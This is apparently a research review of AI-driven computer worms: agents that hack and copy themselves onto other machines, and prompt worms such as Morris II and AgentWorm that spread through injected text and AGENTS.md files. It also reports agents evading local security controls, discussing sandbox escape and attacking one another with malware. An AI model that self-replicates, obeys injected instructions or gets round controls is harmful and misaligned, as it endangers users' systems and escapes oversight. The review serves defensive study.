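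| Model directing the agent | Successful attempts | Model started on the captured machine |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | A different, open-weight model |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | A different, open-weight model |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | A copy of itself |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6–19% | A copy of itself |

Only the two Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT agents could not reach theirs, which stay on their makers' computers, so they had to install a different model. The highest figure therefore measures how well a leading commercial model can break in and set up a weaker, open-weight one. Anthropic could have ended that attack by closing the account, at least until the open-weight model was running.

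The models behind the climb from 6 to 81 per cent differ in kind and size, so the figures don't establish a trend. The two Qwen results are a better sign of progress, because the newer model did better than the older one with less than a quarter as many parameters.

Palisade also let Qwen3.6-27B keep spreading from machine to machine. After one instruction, it spread to computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers stopped the experiment after three stages, while the last copy was still running.

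The test conditions favoured the agents. Palisade told them to replicate, and the harness carried out their commands without anyone reviewing them. Every target had a GPU able to run the model and a flaw that a competent administrator would have fixed. An attacker could supply the instruction and the harness just as easily, so those two conditions do little to weaken the result. The choice of targets matters more, because most computers with a vulnerable website do not also have a large GPU. On a real network, somebody might also notice tens of gigabytes arriving on a web server.

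A worm with a success rate of 33 per cent can still spread if each copy makes more than three attempts, on average, before somebody removes it. At 81 per cent, each copy needs only about 1.2 attempts. How long a copy survives and how many suitable targets it can find in that time could matter as much as the model's skill, but Palisade did not design its experiment to measure either.

### The Toronto worm

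Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested how a worm spreads through a network in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built the worm around an open-weight model released in 2025 that runs on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and they did not retrain it. They have not named the model, and they withheld much of the harness to make the worm harder to rebuild.

The test network imitated a company's. Its 33 virtual machines stood in for servers, workstations and small connected devices, and ran many versions of Linux and Windows. Some had documented flaws that attackers had exploited, including the one that WannaCry and NotPetya used. Others had general weaknesses, such as default passwords or a website that passed visitors' text to its database unchecked. The worm started on one machine and had no information about the rest.

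Each copy looked for other machines, chose one and examined the services running on it. The copy then tried to break in, gain administrator rights and start a new copy of itself there. The harness divided this work into eight phases and prompted the model with a series of narrow questions in each. In one call the model drew up a plan, and in another it compared the plan with what had already failed. It then chose a command, summarised the result and judged whether the attack was making progress. After several failures in a row, the harness made the model try a different idea. If nothing worked, the copy moved to another target.

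Guan and colleagues built the harness this way because small models lose track of long tasks. On its own, such a model would retry an attack that had already failed, or try to gain administrator rights on a machine it had not yet entered. Small models also store less knowledge, so one might identify a flaw in a website but lack the details needed to write an attack on it. The harness therefore looked up published flaws in a database and added advice from a prepared library when it seemed relevant.

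The best evidence that the worm chose its own attacks comes from the general weaknesses, for which no ready-made exploit existed. The worm identified these about as often as it identified documented flaws (83 per cent of attempts against 80), and it was about as successful at exploiting them (55 per cent against 52, with each machine counted equally). It also did about as well without a standard toolkit of exploits as with one. A worm with a fixed list of attacks could have done this only if its author had foreseen each machine's configuration.

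It is harder to say how much of the choosing the model did. Much of the harness is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the prepared advice was general hints or something close to step-by-step instructions. Guan and colleagues are working with the university on a way for vetted researchers to request the code, which would help to settle this.

The model was better at picking an attack than at carrying it out. Only 44 per cent of attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the worm had found the right flaw and a suitable technique but made a mechanical mistake, such as a misplaced quotation mark or a wrong setting. In another quarter, it had identified the type of flaw but could not locate it on the machine. Better models should make fewer mechanical mistakes, since developers train them to write correct code.

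Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The harness gave the worm public information about these flaws, and the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts. Copies skip machines already controlled by another copy, so the worm probably took each of the three in nearly all of the 15 runs (the successes were 13, 13 and 15). This result is more worrying than the attack on WannaCry's old flaw, because many owners take weeks to patch. But the worm found no zero-days. It relied on others to discover each flaw and, for two of the three, to publish instructions for exploiting it.

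### How far and how fast did it spread?

Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times for seven days each. The averages were:

| Stage reached | Machines out of 33 | Share of the network | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm correctly identified the flaw | 31.3 | 95% | n/a |
| Worm gained an administrator's rights | 23.1 | 70% | 74% |
| New copy started running | 20.4 | 62% | 88% |

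The paper says the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of the network. That seems to be a slip, because 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent. The 73.8 per cent figure matches 23.1 out of 31.3.

The 88 per cent success rate in the last step depended heavily on tools that packaged the worm's code, installed what it needed and launched it. The researchers wrote these tools because the model kept making errors when it had to install the worm by writing its own commands. The model took over when a tool failed on an unusual system. The worm worked out how to break in, but the way it copied itself was fairly conventional, because people had written most of the procedure.

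The worm took about five days to reach half the network, or roughly seven hours per new machine across all its copies. Several copies worked at once, so seven hours is not necessarily how long any one copy took to infect a machine. Guan and colleagues attribute the slow pace to the worm having to query the model hundreds of times for each target.

The worm spread at a roughly steady rate and then slowed as only the difficult machines remained, whereas Code Red grew exponentially at first. One likely reason is that all the copies shared a fixed supply of computing power. The researchers had 30 GPUs, which could answer about 150 requests at a time, or ten for each of the 15 simultaneous runs. Extra copies in a run had to share those ten. The worm also reserved each target for one copy, so on such a small network few targets were soon left for new copies. Growth this steady has no fixed doubling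 time, and nobody can use it to predict how fast the worm would spread on the internet.

### Whose computers ran the model?

Guan and colleagues designed the worm to run on stolen computing power. When a copy captures a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs the model there, and copies on weaker machines send their queries to that machine. If it fails, they switch to another. With this design, the attacker pays nothing for each new infection, no AI company can cut the worm off, and defenders have no central machine to disable.

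The main experiment did not test this. The researchers had too few GPUs to attach real ones to the test machines in every run, so they used their shared pool to process all the worm's requests to the model. A copy on a captured machine passed its requests back to the copy that had launched it, and so on until they reached the first machine, which forwarded them to the pool. Switching off that first machine would have cut every other copy off from the model. The worm is designed to have no central weak point, but the week-long runs did not show this in practice.

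In a separate test of the missing step, the researchers attached real GPUs to the five machines meant to have them, gave the worm an administrator's password for each, and had it install the model. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Launching a copy that relied on the shared pool worked in 30 of 32, so getting the model to run was the harder part. Together the two experiments make the full design plausible, but neither had the worm break into a machine, install its model there and continue spreading from it. Palisade's Qwen chain did all of this, but only over three stages.

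To show that suitable hardware is common, Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most with enough memory to run their model. The estimate is reasonable because it divides Nvidia's sales by typical prices. But these GPUs are concentrated where AI runs on a large scale, and an ordinary office may have none. A worm there would have to send its queries to captured machines elsewhere, and a firewall that restricts outgoing connections could block them.

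### What did the test make easy?

Every machine could reach all the others and had at least one flaw that the worm could exploit. None ran antivirus software, an active firewall or any program that responds to intrusions. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that even basic division of the network into separate parts would substantially limit the worm.

The share of machines that are vulnerable probably matters most. Slammer could try thousands of addresses a second, so it lost little time on useless ones. A worm that queries a model hundreds of times about each target loses far more time when an attack fails. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable, and the worm had spent as long on each of the others as on those it captured, a new infection would have taken about three days instead of seven hours. A better worm would give up sooner, but it would still lose time that a worm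 with fixed attacks does not.

The experiment also shows less about patching than its summary suggests. Guan and colleagues argue that patching one flaw will not stop a worm that can look for others. That must be true of machines with several flaws. But they did not test a network in which some machines were fully patched, and such machines would presumably have resisted the worm, since it used only known flaws and weaknesses.

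Guan and colleagues made other choices that left their worm weaker than a criminal's might be. They gave it no way to hide, and it left obvious traces, such as new login keys and the same password reused across machines. They chose a model already behind the best available. They also kept the worm from using any commercial AI accounts it might find on captured machines, though an attacker would have no reason to avoid them.

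On several occasions the worm changed its own code after an attack or a copying attempt had failed, in some cases to get past local security controls. This is a warning for similar research, because it meant that no safeguard inside a captured machine could be trusted, including the worm's own logs. The researchers had put their containment outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach it, and they checked each reported infection independently.

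The worm's most important feature may be that it could tailor its attacks without taking up a skilled intruder's time. Older worms also needed almost no extra work per victim, but they had to rely on one attack, or a few, that worked on many machines. Skilled intruders could tailor an attack to a single organisation, but it took them a long time. Removing that work would make small organisations with unusual systems worth attacking. The Toronto experiment supports the claim that a worm can tailor its attacks. It doesn't yet show that such a worm would be worth running against a defended network, where it would need more attempts and would have less time before somebody noticed.

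### Televisions and other cheap devices

A worm that could run on cheap household devices would not need to capture large GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested parts of this idea for Anthropic and concluded that small models might be months away from managing it.

*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the researchers began by buying 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each. None had enough memory for Google's Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, so they split the model across all 15. It ran at 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, a 400-token reply (about 300 words) takes 17 minutes. The Toronto worm's hundreds of calls suggest that a worm might need 300 such replies to deal with one target, which would take the 15 boxes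 together three and a half days. A simple target would take less time, but this helps explain why Zhou and Freeman expect such a worm to double only every few days.

In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a language model running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. This skill is different from breaking in, but it is an advantage over older worms, whose authors had to prepare for each kind of machine in advance, as Morris did for the VAX and the Sun-3.

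The third test came closest to a worm. The researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and started an agent on one. It had to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four out of five trials. Five trials are too few for a precise success rate, and this result is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 30 and 99 per cent.

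Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence. Much of the difficulty is that the chance of failure grows with each step. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete a ten-step task in about 35 per cent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete it in about 90 per cent. A modest improvement in each step can therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

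Small models also improved without retraining when they left notes for later copies. On the setup task, the first generation succeeded 45 per cent of the time, and later generations succeeded up to 84 per cent of the time. A worm that did this could get better at handling a type of device as it spread, but later copies would also inherit any errors in the notes.

The third test mainly measured whether a model could install itself on device after device, rather than whether it could break into them. The researchers left a debugging connection open on every target, with no password, and a conventional program could have used it too. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) likewise describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that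 the researchers call these results an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

GLM-5.2 is also too large for a TV box with 4 gigabytes of memory, so a worm that relied on it would have to run the model somewhere else and would lose the supposed advantage of having nothing central to shut down. The models that might fit on such devices could not finish the test.

Gregory Kurtzer, the head of the software company CIQ, dismissed the experiment as "engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers had used their own software to launch the AI programs, that they had told the programs to spread, and that the targets required no password. His second objection is weak, because anyone who released a worm would tell it to spread too. The missing passwords are a more serious limitation, and so is the launching software if it did work that a real worm would have to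 do itself. But Mirai got into household devices by using their factory-set passwords, so a worm aimed at such devices might not need a sophisticated way in.

Saxton ran a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 at home, on the cheap computer that controls some of his lights. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices. It correctly turned "about a third" into 33, then issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one evening's test of a model far smaller than those Zhou and Freeman relied on, but it illustrates the kind of mistake that breaks a long sequence of steps.

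Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small self-replicating models may be possible soon after. The first forecast is plausible, given that Qwen's newer, smaller model outperformed its predecessor in Palisade's tests. The second depends on more than a better model, because a worm on TV boxes would also have to get past any passwords it encountered, move gigabytes of weights over home connections, and run on devices that may be busy playing video.

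The worm would spread slowly but could still do harm. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, one would become a million in about 60 days. Defenders would have far more time to respond than they had with Slammer, but somebody would have to clean the same kinds of neglected devices that Mirai infected.

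## Can text spread like a worm between AI agents?

The Toronto worm used a language model to break into computers. A prompt worm is only text, and it spreads when an AI agent reads it, follows its instructions and passes it on to other agents. Researchers have built several since 2024, all in test systems.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives a single stream of text. For an email assistant, the stream contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and any messages the assistant has opened. The model has no reliable way to tell which parts are instructions to follow and which are material to work on. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in text that the model will read. The injection is direct if the attacker types it to the model, and indirect if an agent reads it in an email, a web page or a file.

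Imagine a new secretary whose employer leaves notes in the same tray as the day's post. If one letter contains the line "send our client list to this address", a secretary who can't tell the notes from the post may send the list.

The Morris worm's finger attack also turned incoming data into instructions, but a programmer could fix the finger server by limiting the length of a line. No such check works on a prompt, because any sentence could be an instruction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI thinks prompt injection will probably never go away completely.

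Training can make the attacks fail more often. According to OpenAI's October figures, one of its newest models resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

An injection can become a worm if the agent that reads it can also send text to other agents. The agent has to copy the injection into something they will read, and they have to do the same. As with Melissa, the outbreak grows only if each agent that copies the text causes, on average, more than one other to copy it. In tests of GPT-6 Sol, 2.87 per cent of indirect injections succeeded. If the same share of agents that read the text copied it onward, each would have to reach at least 35 others (1/0.0287), fewer than the 50 to which Melissa mailed itself. The comparison is rough, because a worm has to make the agent copy the text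 as well as obey it, while an attacker can keep searching for wording that works better than average.

### Morris II

In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi described what they called the first worm aimed at AI-powered applications. They named it Morris II because Cornell students had written both it and the 1988 original. (Stav Cohen is not Fred Cohen, who studied viruses in the 1980s.)

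The researchers wrote their own email assistant and ran it on virtual machines, so that the worm could not escape. Before answering a message, the assistant searched the user's stored emails for the most relevant ones and gave them to the model as background. The worm spread in three steps:

1. The attacker sent an email containing the worm to Alice, whose assistant stored it.
2. Bob wrote to Alice. Her assistant retrieved the attacker's email as background, and the model obeyed it. The reply to Bob contained the worm's text, along with addresses and telephone numbers from Alice's other emails.
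3. Bob's assistant stored the reply, and the worm waited there for somebody to write to Bob.

Nobody had to click on anything. The researchers tested this version with Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4, using 50 real emails from one author's account and varying how many the assistant retrieved. Retrieving more emails made the search more likely to include the infected one, but made Gemini less likely to copy the worm. With 5 to 15 emails, Gemini copied the worm and leaked data every time the infected email was included, but the search included it only 5 to 10 per cent of the time. With 35 or more, the search included it at least 65 per cent of the time, but Gemini then copied the worm and leaked data in at most 30 per cent of cases.

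The worm did best in between, with 20 to 30 emails. Cohen and colleagues estimate that it would then infect a new assistant once in every two to five messages received. Their ranges suggest a rate nearer one in four to six, since retrieval rose from about 20 to 60 per cent as copying fell from about 80 to 40 per cent.

A second version hid its instruction in a picture by making changes too small to see. The assistant had correctly classified the original email, a genuine advertisement from a drone maker, as spam. When the altered picture was attached, the open-weight model LLaVA classified the email as a message to forward and chose recipients from the user's recent correspondence. Making the picture required access to the parameters of that model or a similar one.

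The researchers later repeated the email test with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in one configuration, about one reply in five infected a new assistant. The conference version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), reports that each infected assistant infected 20 others within one to three days. At a rate of one infection per five replies, infecting 20 assistants would take about 100 replies. The estimate therefore depends on busy mailboxes, owners who let an assistant answer without checking its replies, and correspondents who nearly all use a similar assistant. Few people used email that way in 2024.

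### AgentWorm

By 2026 many people were running agents with much more freedom. OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers, can run commands, edit files and exchange messages on more than 50 platforms. It had over 40,000 active installations in April 2026. Each installation has a file of standing instructions, AGENTS.md, which the software gives to the model at the start of every session. The agent can edit this file.

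Zhang, Wei and colleagues built a worm around the AGENTS.md file and first described it in March (*AgentWorm*, 2026). An infected agent persuades another to add some lines to its AGENTS.md. The second agent then carries out the worm's task whenever it starts, and urges other agents it meets to add the same lines. Morris II, by contrast, kept its text among a user's old emails, where it did nothing until a search retrieved it.

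The researchers ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network. The worm approached its victims by sharing a link to a web page, recommending an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or sending the lines directly in a message. The researchers tested each route with five models and three harmful tasks, running each combination 50 times for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the victim saved the lines, carried out the task after a restart and passed the worm on.

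| Model | Web page | Add-on | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Models that tended to reject instructions in links and messages mostly still followed those in add-ons. This may be because an add-on normally comes with setup instructions, so a request to change a settings file looks routine. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the figures are a poor guide to agents that run on those companies' models.

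Allowing the worm three attempts per victim raised its success rate from 54 to 78 per cent with DeepSeek and from 22 to 40 per cent with Kimi. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success each time, the rates would have risen to about 90 and 53 per cent. Some refusals therefore seem to have been consistent across attempts, while others depended partly on chance.

The worm also weakened as it travelled by direct message, because each agent reworded it slightly, and a firm instruction became a vague suggestion. In chains of up to five agents, 74 per cent of direct-message hops succeeded, compared with 96 per cent for add-ons, which agents passed on unchanged. At those rates, 22 per cent of message chains and 82 per cent of add-on chains would complete five hops.

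Zhang and colleagues then used the kind of epidemic model that fits Code Red to project an outbreak among 40,000 agents. If each agent met five others per cycle and owners cleaned 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle, infections would level off at 95 to 97 per cent of all agents. The researchers chose the figure of five contacts instead of measuring it, and the projection depends heavily on it. With one contact per cycle, and owners cleaning half the infected agents, the worm would die out. The test network also lacked the ordinary messages of a real channel, and people who might have noticed one agent sending another a request to change its settings.

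The most specific written rule tested as a defence told the agent never to change its own files at a stranger's request. It cut the worm's success rate from 65 to 37 per cent with four of the models. Restricting which commands the agent could run stopped the harmful tasks, but infected agents still spread the worm. A sandbox, a sealed-off workspace whose changes disappear when the session ends, stopped every attack.

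OpenClaw already included the sandbox, but it was off by default. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable configuration files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and none of them enabled it. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but many of these owners cared about security, since 62 per cent of the files set up a password or similar check on who could use the agent. That check did not stop a worm that arrived through a conversation the agent was already allowed to have.

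### Text that waits in a file

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, studied the same weakness in three agent programs, which they have not named because the developers are still working on fixes. Their software searched the programs' source code and found 31 files that the agent could write to and the model would later read. The model received 26 of these files as part of the user's request and the other five as background instructions. It was more likely to obey an attacker's text when that text was in the user's request.

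Task lists were especially useful to a worm. Many agents start on a schedule, read such a list and act on it, so an agent might save a stranger's text in the afternoon and act on it at night with nobody watching. In the tests, a single message started chains of three infections with no further human action, including one chain that crossed between different agent programs. Zha and Wang also found wording that survived summarising better than ordinary text, so the rewording that slowed AgentWorm may not be a dependable defence.

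The study reports that two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, obeyed the worm 100 per cent of the time, but it does not give the number of trials. Both were small models from earlier generations. The study is better evidence that the design of these programs allows a worm than of how often a worm would succeed against a current model.

Their defence starts from the order of events in an infection:

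W(f, t₁), then R(f, t₂), then A(t₃), where t₁ < t₂ < t₃

Here W means that untrusted text enters a file f, R that the model reads f, and A that the agent does something risky, such as sending a message or running a command. Ordinary permissions don't help much, because an agent may legitimately do each of these things. The defence, called RTW-A, blocks the sequence:

- The software labels text as untrusted if it came from outside, or if the agent wrote it after reading something from outside.
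- It refuses to show a file with this label to a model that is free to take risky actions.
- Some outside text, such as a new email, has to reach the model. After that, the software blocks risky actions or asks a person to approve them.
- It locks the agent's core instruction files and admits only short, structured entries to its long-term memory.

The model never has to judge whether a piece of text is safe. Zha and Wang prove that a worm cannot complete its cycle under these rules. If the worm's text is in a labelled file, the software won't show it to the model, and if the text comes directly from outside, the agent cannot act after reading it. The proof assumes that the software never loses a label and checks every read and every risky action, which would be hard to guarantee in a program with thousands of add-ons.

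RTW-A blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated, but they tested it on only one of the three programs. They say it did not disrupt normal work, though they give no figures for delays or for legitimate actions it blocked. The disruption could be considerable. For example, an assistant that answers emails from strangers has to read outside text and then send a message, which the rules forbid without approval.

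Their results also raise a doubt about the sandbox that stopped AgentWorm. When Zha and Wang prevented agents from writing files, the worm could no longer persist but could still spread. Zhang and colleagues used only fresh conversations to check whether a victim passed the worm on, so they could have missed a worm that spread within a single session.

### Do newer models resist?

In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues tested whether AI agents could talk each other into new goals. They put six agents to work on a shared coding project and told one to spread an idea, such as a love of whales or the belief that AI should dominate people. They counted another agent as converted only if it recorded the idea as its own in its memory file.

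Harmless ideas spread in all the models tested. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. When the first agent could message only one other, and the idea had to spread through that agent, the rest seldom took it up.

Adding a short warning about such ideas to the agents' instructions stopped them almost completely, while written rules were much less effective against AgentWorm. The difference is likely due both to the experiments' different models and attacks and to the placement of AgentWorm's lines in the same trusted file as the owner's rules, since models often gave both equal weight.

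OpenAI has since found that its own models can copy injections. GPT-Red, a system the company trained to attack its models, discovered such text in June 2026, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). In one simulated task, an agent replying to an email quoted the whole message, including its hidden instructions. Getting an agent to do this is easy, since mail programs routinely quote earlier messages. In another simulation, an agent deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file.

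In OpenAI's examples, one agent reproduced the text, but the company did not test whether a second agent would do the same. Most of the examples used versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, but one used the larger GPT-5.5. OpenAI now trains its models to resist self-copying text. By late September it had seen no sign of these attacks in a real incident, according to a Chinese report, CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026).

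### Outside the laboratory

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and brought many of them together in public. An agent joined by installing instructions that told it to return every few hours and follow any new instructions posted by the site. Critics warned that anyone who took over the site could direct all these agents at once. They also pointed out that any post might contain a prompt injection, and that many of the agents reading it had access to their owners' email and files.

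The first warning soon looked justified when, in February, the security company Wiz found that strangers could read and change Moltbook's database, including posts that other people's agents were reading. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of hearing about it. The conditions for a prompt worm had existed, though the episode does not seem to have produced one.

Prompt injections that don't copy themselves have worked against commercial products. In September 2026 the security company Zenity described flaws, by then fixed, in Salesforce's Agentforce that let an attacker take over a company's agents by filling in a sales enquiry form. Cross reports that the agents would then hand over customer records.

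Agents have also left messages for each other on a public website. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's made 18,000 posts there, probably during internal tests.

Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread widely among software developers, did not need AI. It appeared in September 2025 in npm, a public library from which JavaScript programmers download packages of code. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If it found a key that let the developer publish on npm, it added itself to the developer's other packages and published new versions of them. Anyone who installed one of those could spread the worm further. It infected more than 500 packages, and a second version of the worm followed in November.

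Like the Morris worm's password attacks, Shai-Hulud needed no software flaw. It used valid npm keys that it found stored on developers' computers, so it did not have to guess them.

Coding agents could give a prompt worm the same opening, since they read other people's code and often work with a developer's access keys. A demonstration worm called AgentHopper has already spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories, according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026). Fadilpašić's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (October 2026) reported that agents had run malware because of instructions in an AGENTS.md file. AgentWorm rewrites the same kind of file.

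Email may offer a larger opening later. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, Miessler suggested in August 2026 that an attacker might spend months collecting addresses and wait to release a worm until most people had AI reading their messages. Waiting makes sense because a worm grows only if each infected agent infects more than one other on average. If an infected agent reaches 50 people and one in ten of their agents would copy the worm, it spreads to an average of five more agents when everyone uses one, but only 0.5 when a tenth of them do.

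## How far does the comparison with 1988 hold?

Within a day of the Toronto worm's publication in June 2026, people were comparing it with Morris's. Gary McGraw, who runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, said the new worm should be the same kind of wake-up call (Goldman, 2026, *A new AI-powered computer worm*). He said older worms each relied on one bug, while the new one can try any bug it finds. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* calls the Morris worm "the cautionary tale with teeth".

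The blog post *Agentic AI Security* makes the most detailed comparison. It compares sendmail, finger and rsh to AI agents such as OpenClaw, academic researchers to early adopters, Berkeley Unix machines to the Mac Minis on which early adopters run their agents, and programs to prompts. The post argues that the conditions for a worm are the same as in 1988, except that there are not yet enough connected agents.

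Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher, prefers a later precedent, the years 1999 to 2004. In January 2003 he worked on security at an investment bank that cut itself off from the internet for a week because of the Slammer worm. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026), he expects AI to bring back the conditions of those years by finding flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

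### Likenesses

Like the internet of 1988, many AI agents are open and trusting. They read messages from strangers and act on them. The comparison fits prompt worms better than the Toronto worm, which attacked ordinary computers on a test network with no internal barriers. The shortage of agents may be smaller than the blog post suggests. OpenClaw had 40,000 active installations in April 2026, not far below the 60,000 or so computers on the internet in 1988. The number of other agents each one exchanges messages with matters more, and the AgentWorm researchers had to assume that number.

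Both periods also have systems that mistake data for instructions, as finger and sendmail did in 1988. *Agentic AI Security* compares language models with early PC processors running in "real mode", in which programs and data shared memory and any program could overwrite anything. Security software of that time looked for known patterns and suspicious behaviour, much as filters for prompt injection do now. Later processors kept programs apart, but language models have no such barrier. The comparison is a good reason to expect filters to miss some attacks, but it's no basis for judging whether a better fix exists or when it will come.

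Weak passwords and unsafe defaults are the clearest similarity to 1988, and they help both kinds of AI worm. Dark Reading's *The Morris Worm Turns 30* listed weak passwords and vulnerable software among the problems that remained from 1988. In eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, mentions reused passwords and badly configured databases. OpenClaw's developers shipped it with its sandbox off, much as suppliers had shipped sendmail with its debug mode on.

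Morris did not foresee how fast his worm would multiply. In a recent Anthropic experiment, AI agents produced a worm that nobody had asked for. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that three copies of the same Claude model were each told to move a shared program from Python to another language. Their goals conflicted, and they attacked each other with self-replicating malware. Anthropic deliberately set up the conflict, but says it based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use.

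Papernot stresses that a human launches an AI worm, as happened with his own. A worm launched this way is the simpler danger. Palisade's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) treats agents that copy themselves on their own initiative as a separate threat, which faces additional barriers. The Anthropic experiment falls between the two, because people launched the agents but gave them ordinary work.

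In both periods, demonstrations came before serious harm. But the Toronto worm is more like the Xerox worms or Cohen's viruses than the Morris worm, because its makers kept it contained on an isolated network and published the results. If that comparison is right, the AI equivalent of the Morris worm has not happened yet, and the quiet decade after 1988 is no reason to expect another after June 2026.

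### Differences

McGraw's contrast between one bug and any bug doesn't quite fit 1988. The Morris worm could enter a machine in four ways, two of which needed no software flaw, and it reinfected a machine at Livermore whose owners had already patched sendmail. But four was few enough for defenders to identify and block each one, whereas a model-driven worm can try others.

A worm with more attacks can enter more machines, and fixing any one weakness does less to stop it. Suppose each attack works on 10 per cent of machines, independently of the others. A worm with four attacks can enter 34 per cent of machines (1 - 0.9⁴), and fixing one weakness everywhere cuts that to 27 per cent. A worm with 20 attacks can enter 88 per cent, and the same fix cuts that to 86 per cent.

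Clark, in *Import AI 467*, puts the Toronto worm's chance of completing a full attack at about 37 per cent, and notes that other copies return to machines that resisted the first. At that rate, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 75 per cent of the time. Real attempts are probably less independent, since a machine that defeats one copy may defeat the next for the same reason. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that dividing up networks, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and patching still block the worm's routes.

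Capable models take up gigabytes, which helps defenders for now. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences by attacking them, told Goldman that moving such large files would create unusual traffic that security teams could detect, though this advantage will shrink as models get smaller. Saxton's small model was 768 megabytes, which takes about a minute to copy at 100 megabits a second, but it couldn't reliably control three household devices.

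A worm could also make the traffic less conspicuous. Zhou and Freeman point out that it could download the weights from a public library instead of copying them from the last victim. On a network whose users often download models, the download might look normal. The worm would then rely on a central source that defenders could block, at least until it switched to another.

Unlike in 1988, updates now reach many machines without their owners doing anything. By 2006, most Windows machines that regularly checked for updates had a new patch within two days. But Healey says organisations take 243 days on average to patch a vulnerability. Over five years, the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first confirmed attack has fallen from ten months to three hours. These figures compare the average defender with the fastest attacker, and a first attack is seldom a mass outbreak, so they exaggerate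 how far defenders lag behind attackers. They do suggest that home PCs are a poor guide to how quickly organisations patch. Software updates also can't fix reused passwords.

Defenders also have the same models as attackers, or better ones. Anthropic at first released Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, only to companies responsible for critical software. McGraw praised them for spending millions of dollars on finding and fixing bugs. Ari Herbert-Voss, who runs the security company RunSybil, replied that most organisations already know of more flaws than they can fix. His point fits the history of patching, where the slow step was usually installing a fix that already existed.

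Healey expects AI defences to help mainly organisations with large security budgets and customers of the big AI companies. He thinks they will often miss hospital equipment, industrial machinery, home routers and baby monitors. Clark suggests people may need to release defensive agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells. Reaper removed Creeper in a similar way in the early 1970s, but only on a few machines whose operators had agreed to the experiment. A defensive agent on the open internet would have to enter computers without their owners' consent.

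This time researchers have also published tests in advance. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center built four simple agents and tested whether they could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. Black and colleagues later tested similar abilities with RepliBench. In 1988 nobody had measured how well a program could spread across the internet, though people had warned for years about weak passwords and trusted machines. Better measurements make a warning harder to dismiss, but the warnings before 1988 were also specific, and most sites did not act on them.

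### A race with assumed numbers

Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on household devices to have a "doubling time of days". If it doubled every two days and nobody removed it, it would take 16.2 doublings, or about 32 days, to grow from one machine to 75,000, which is about the number Slammer infected within minutes.

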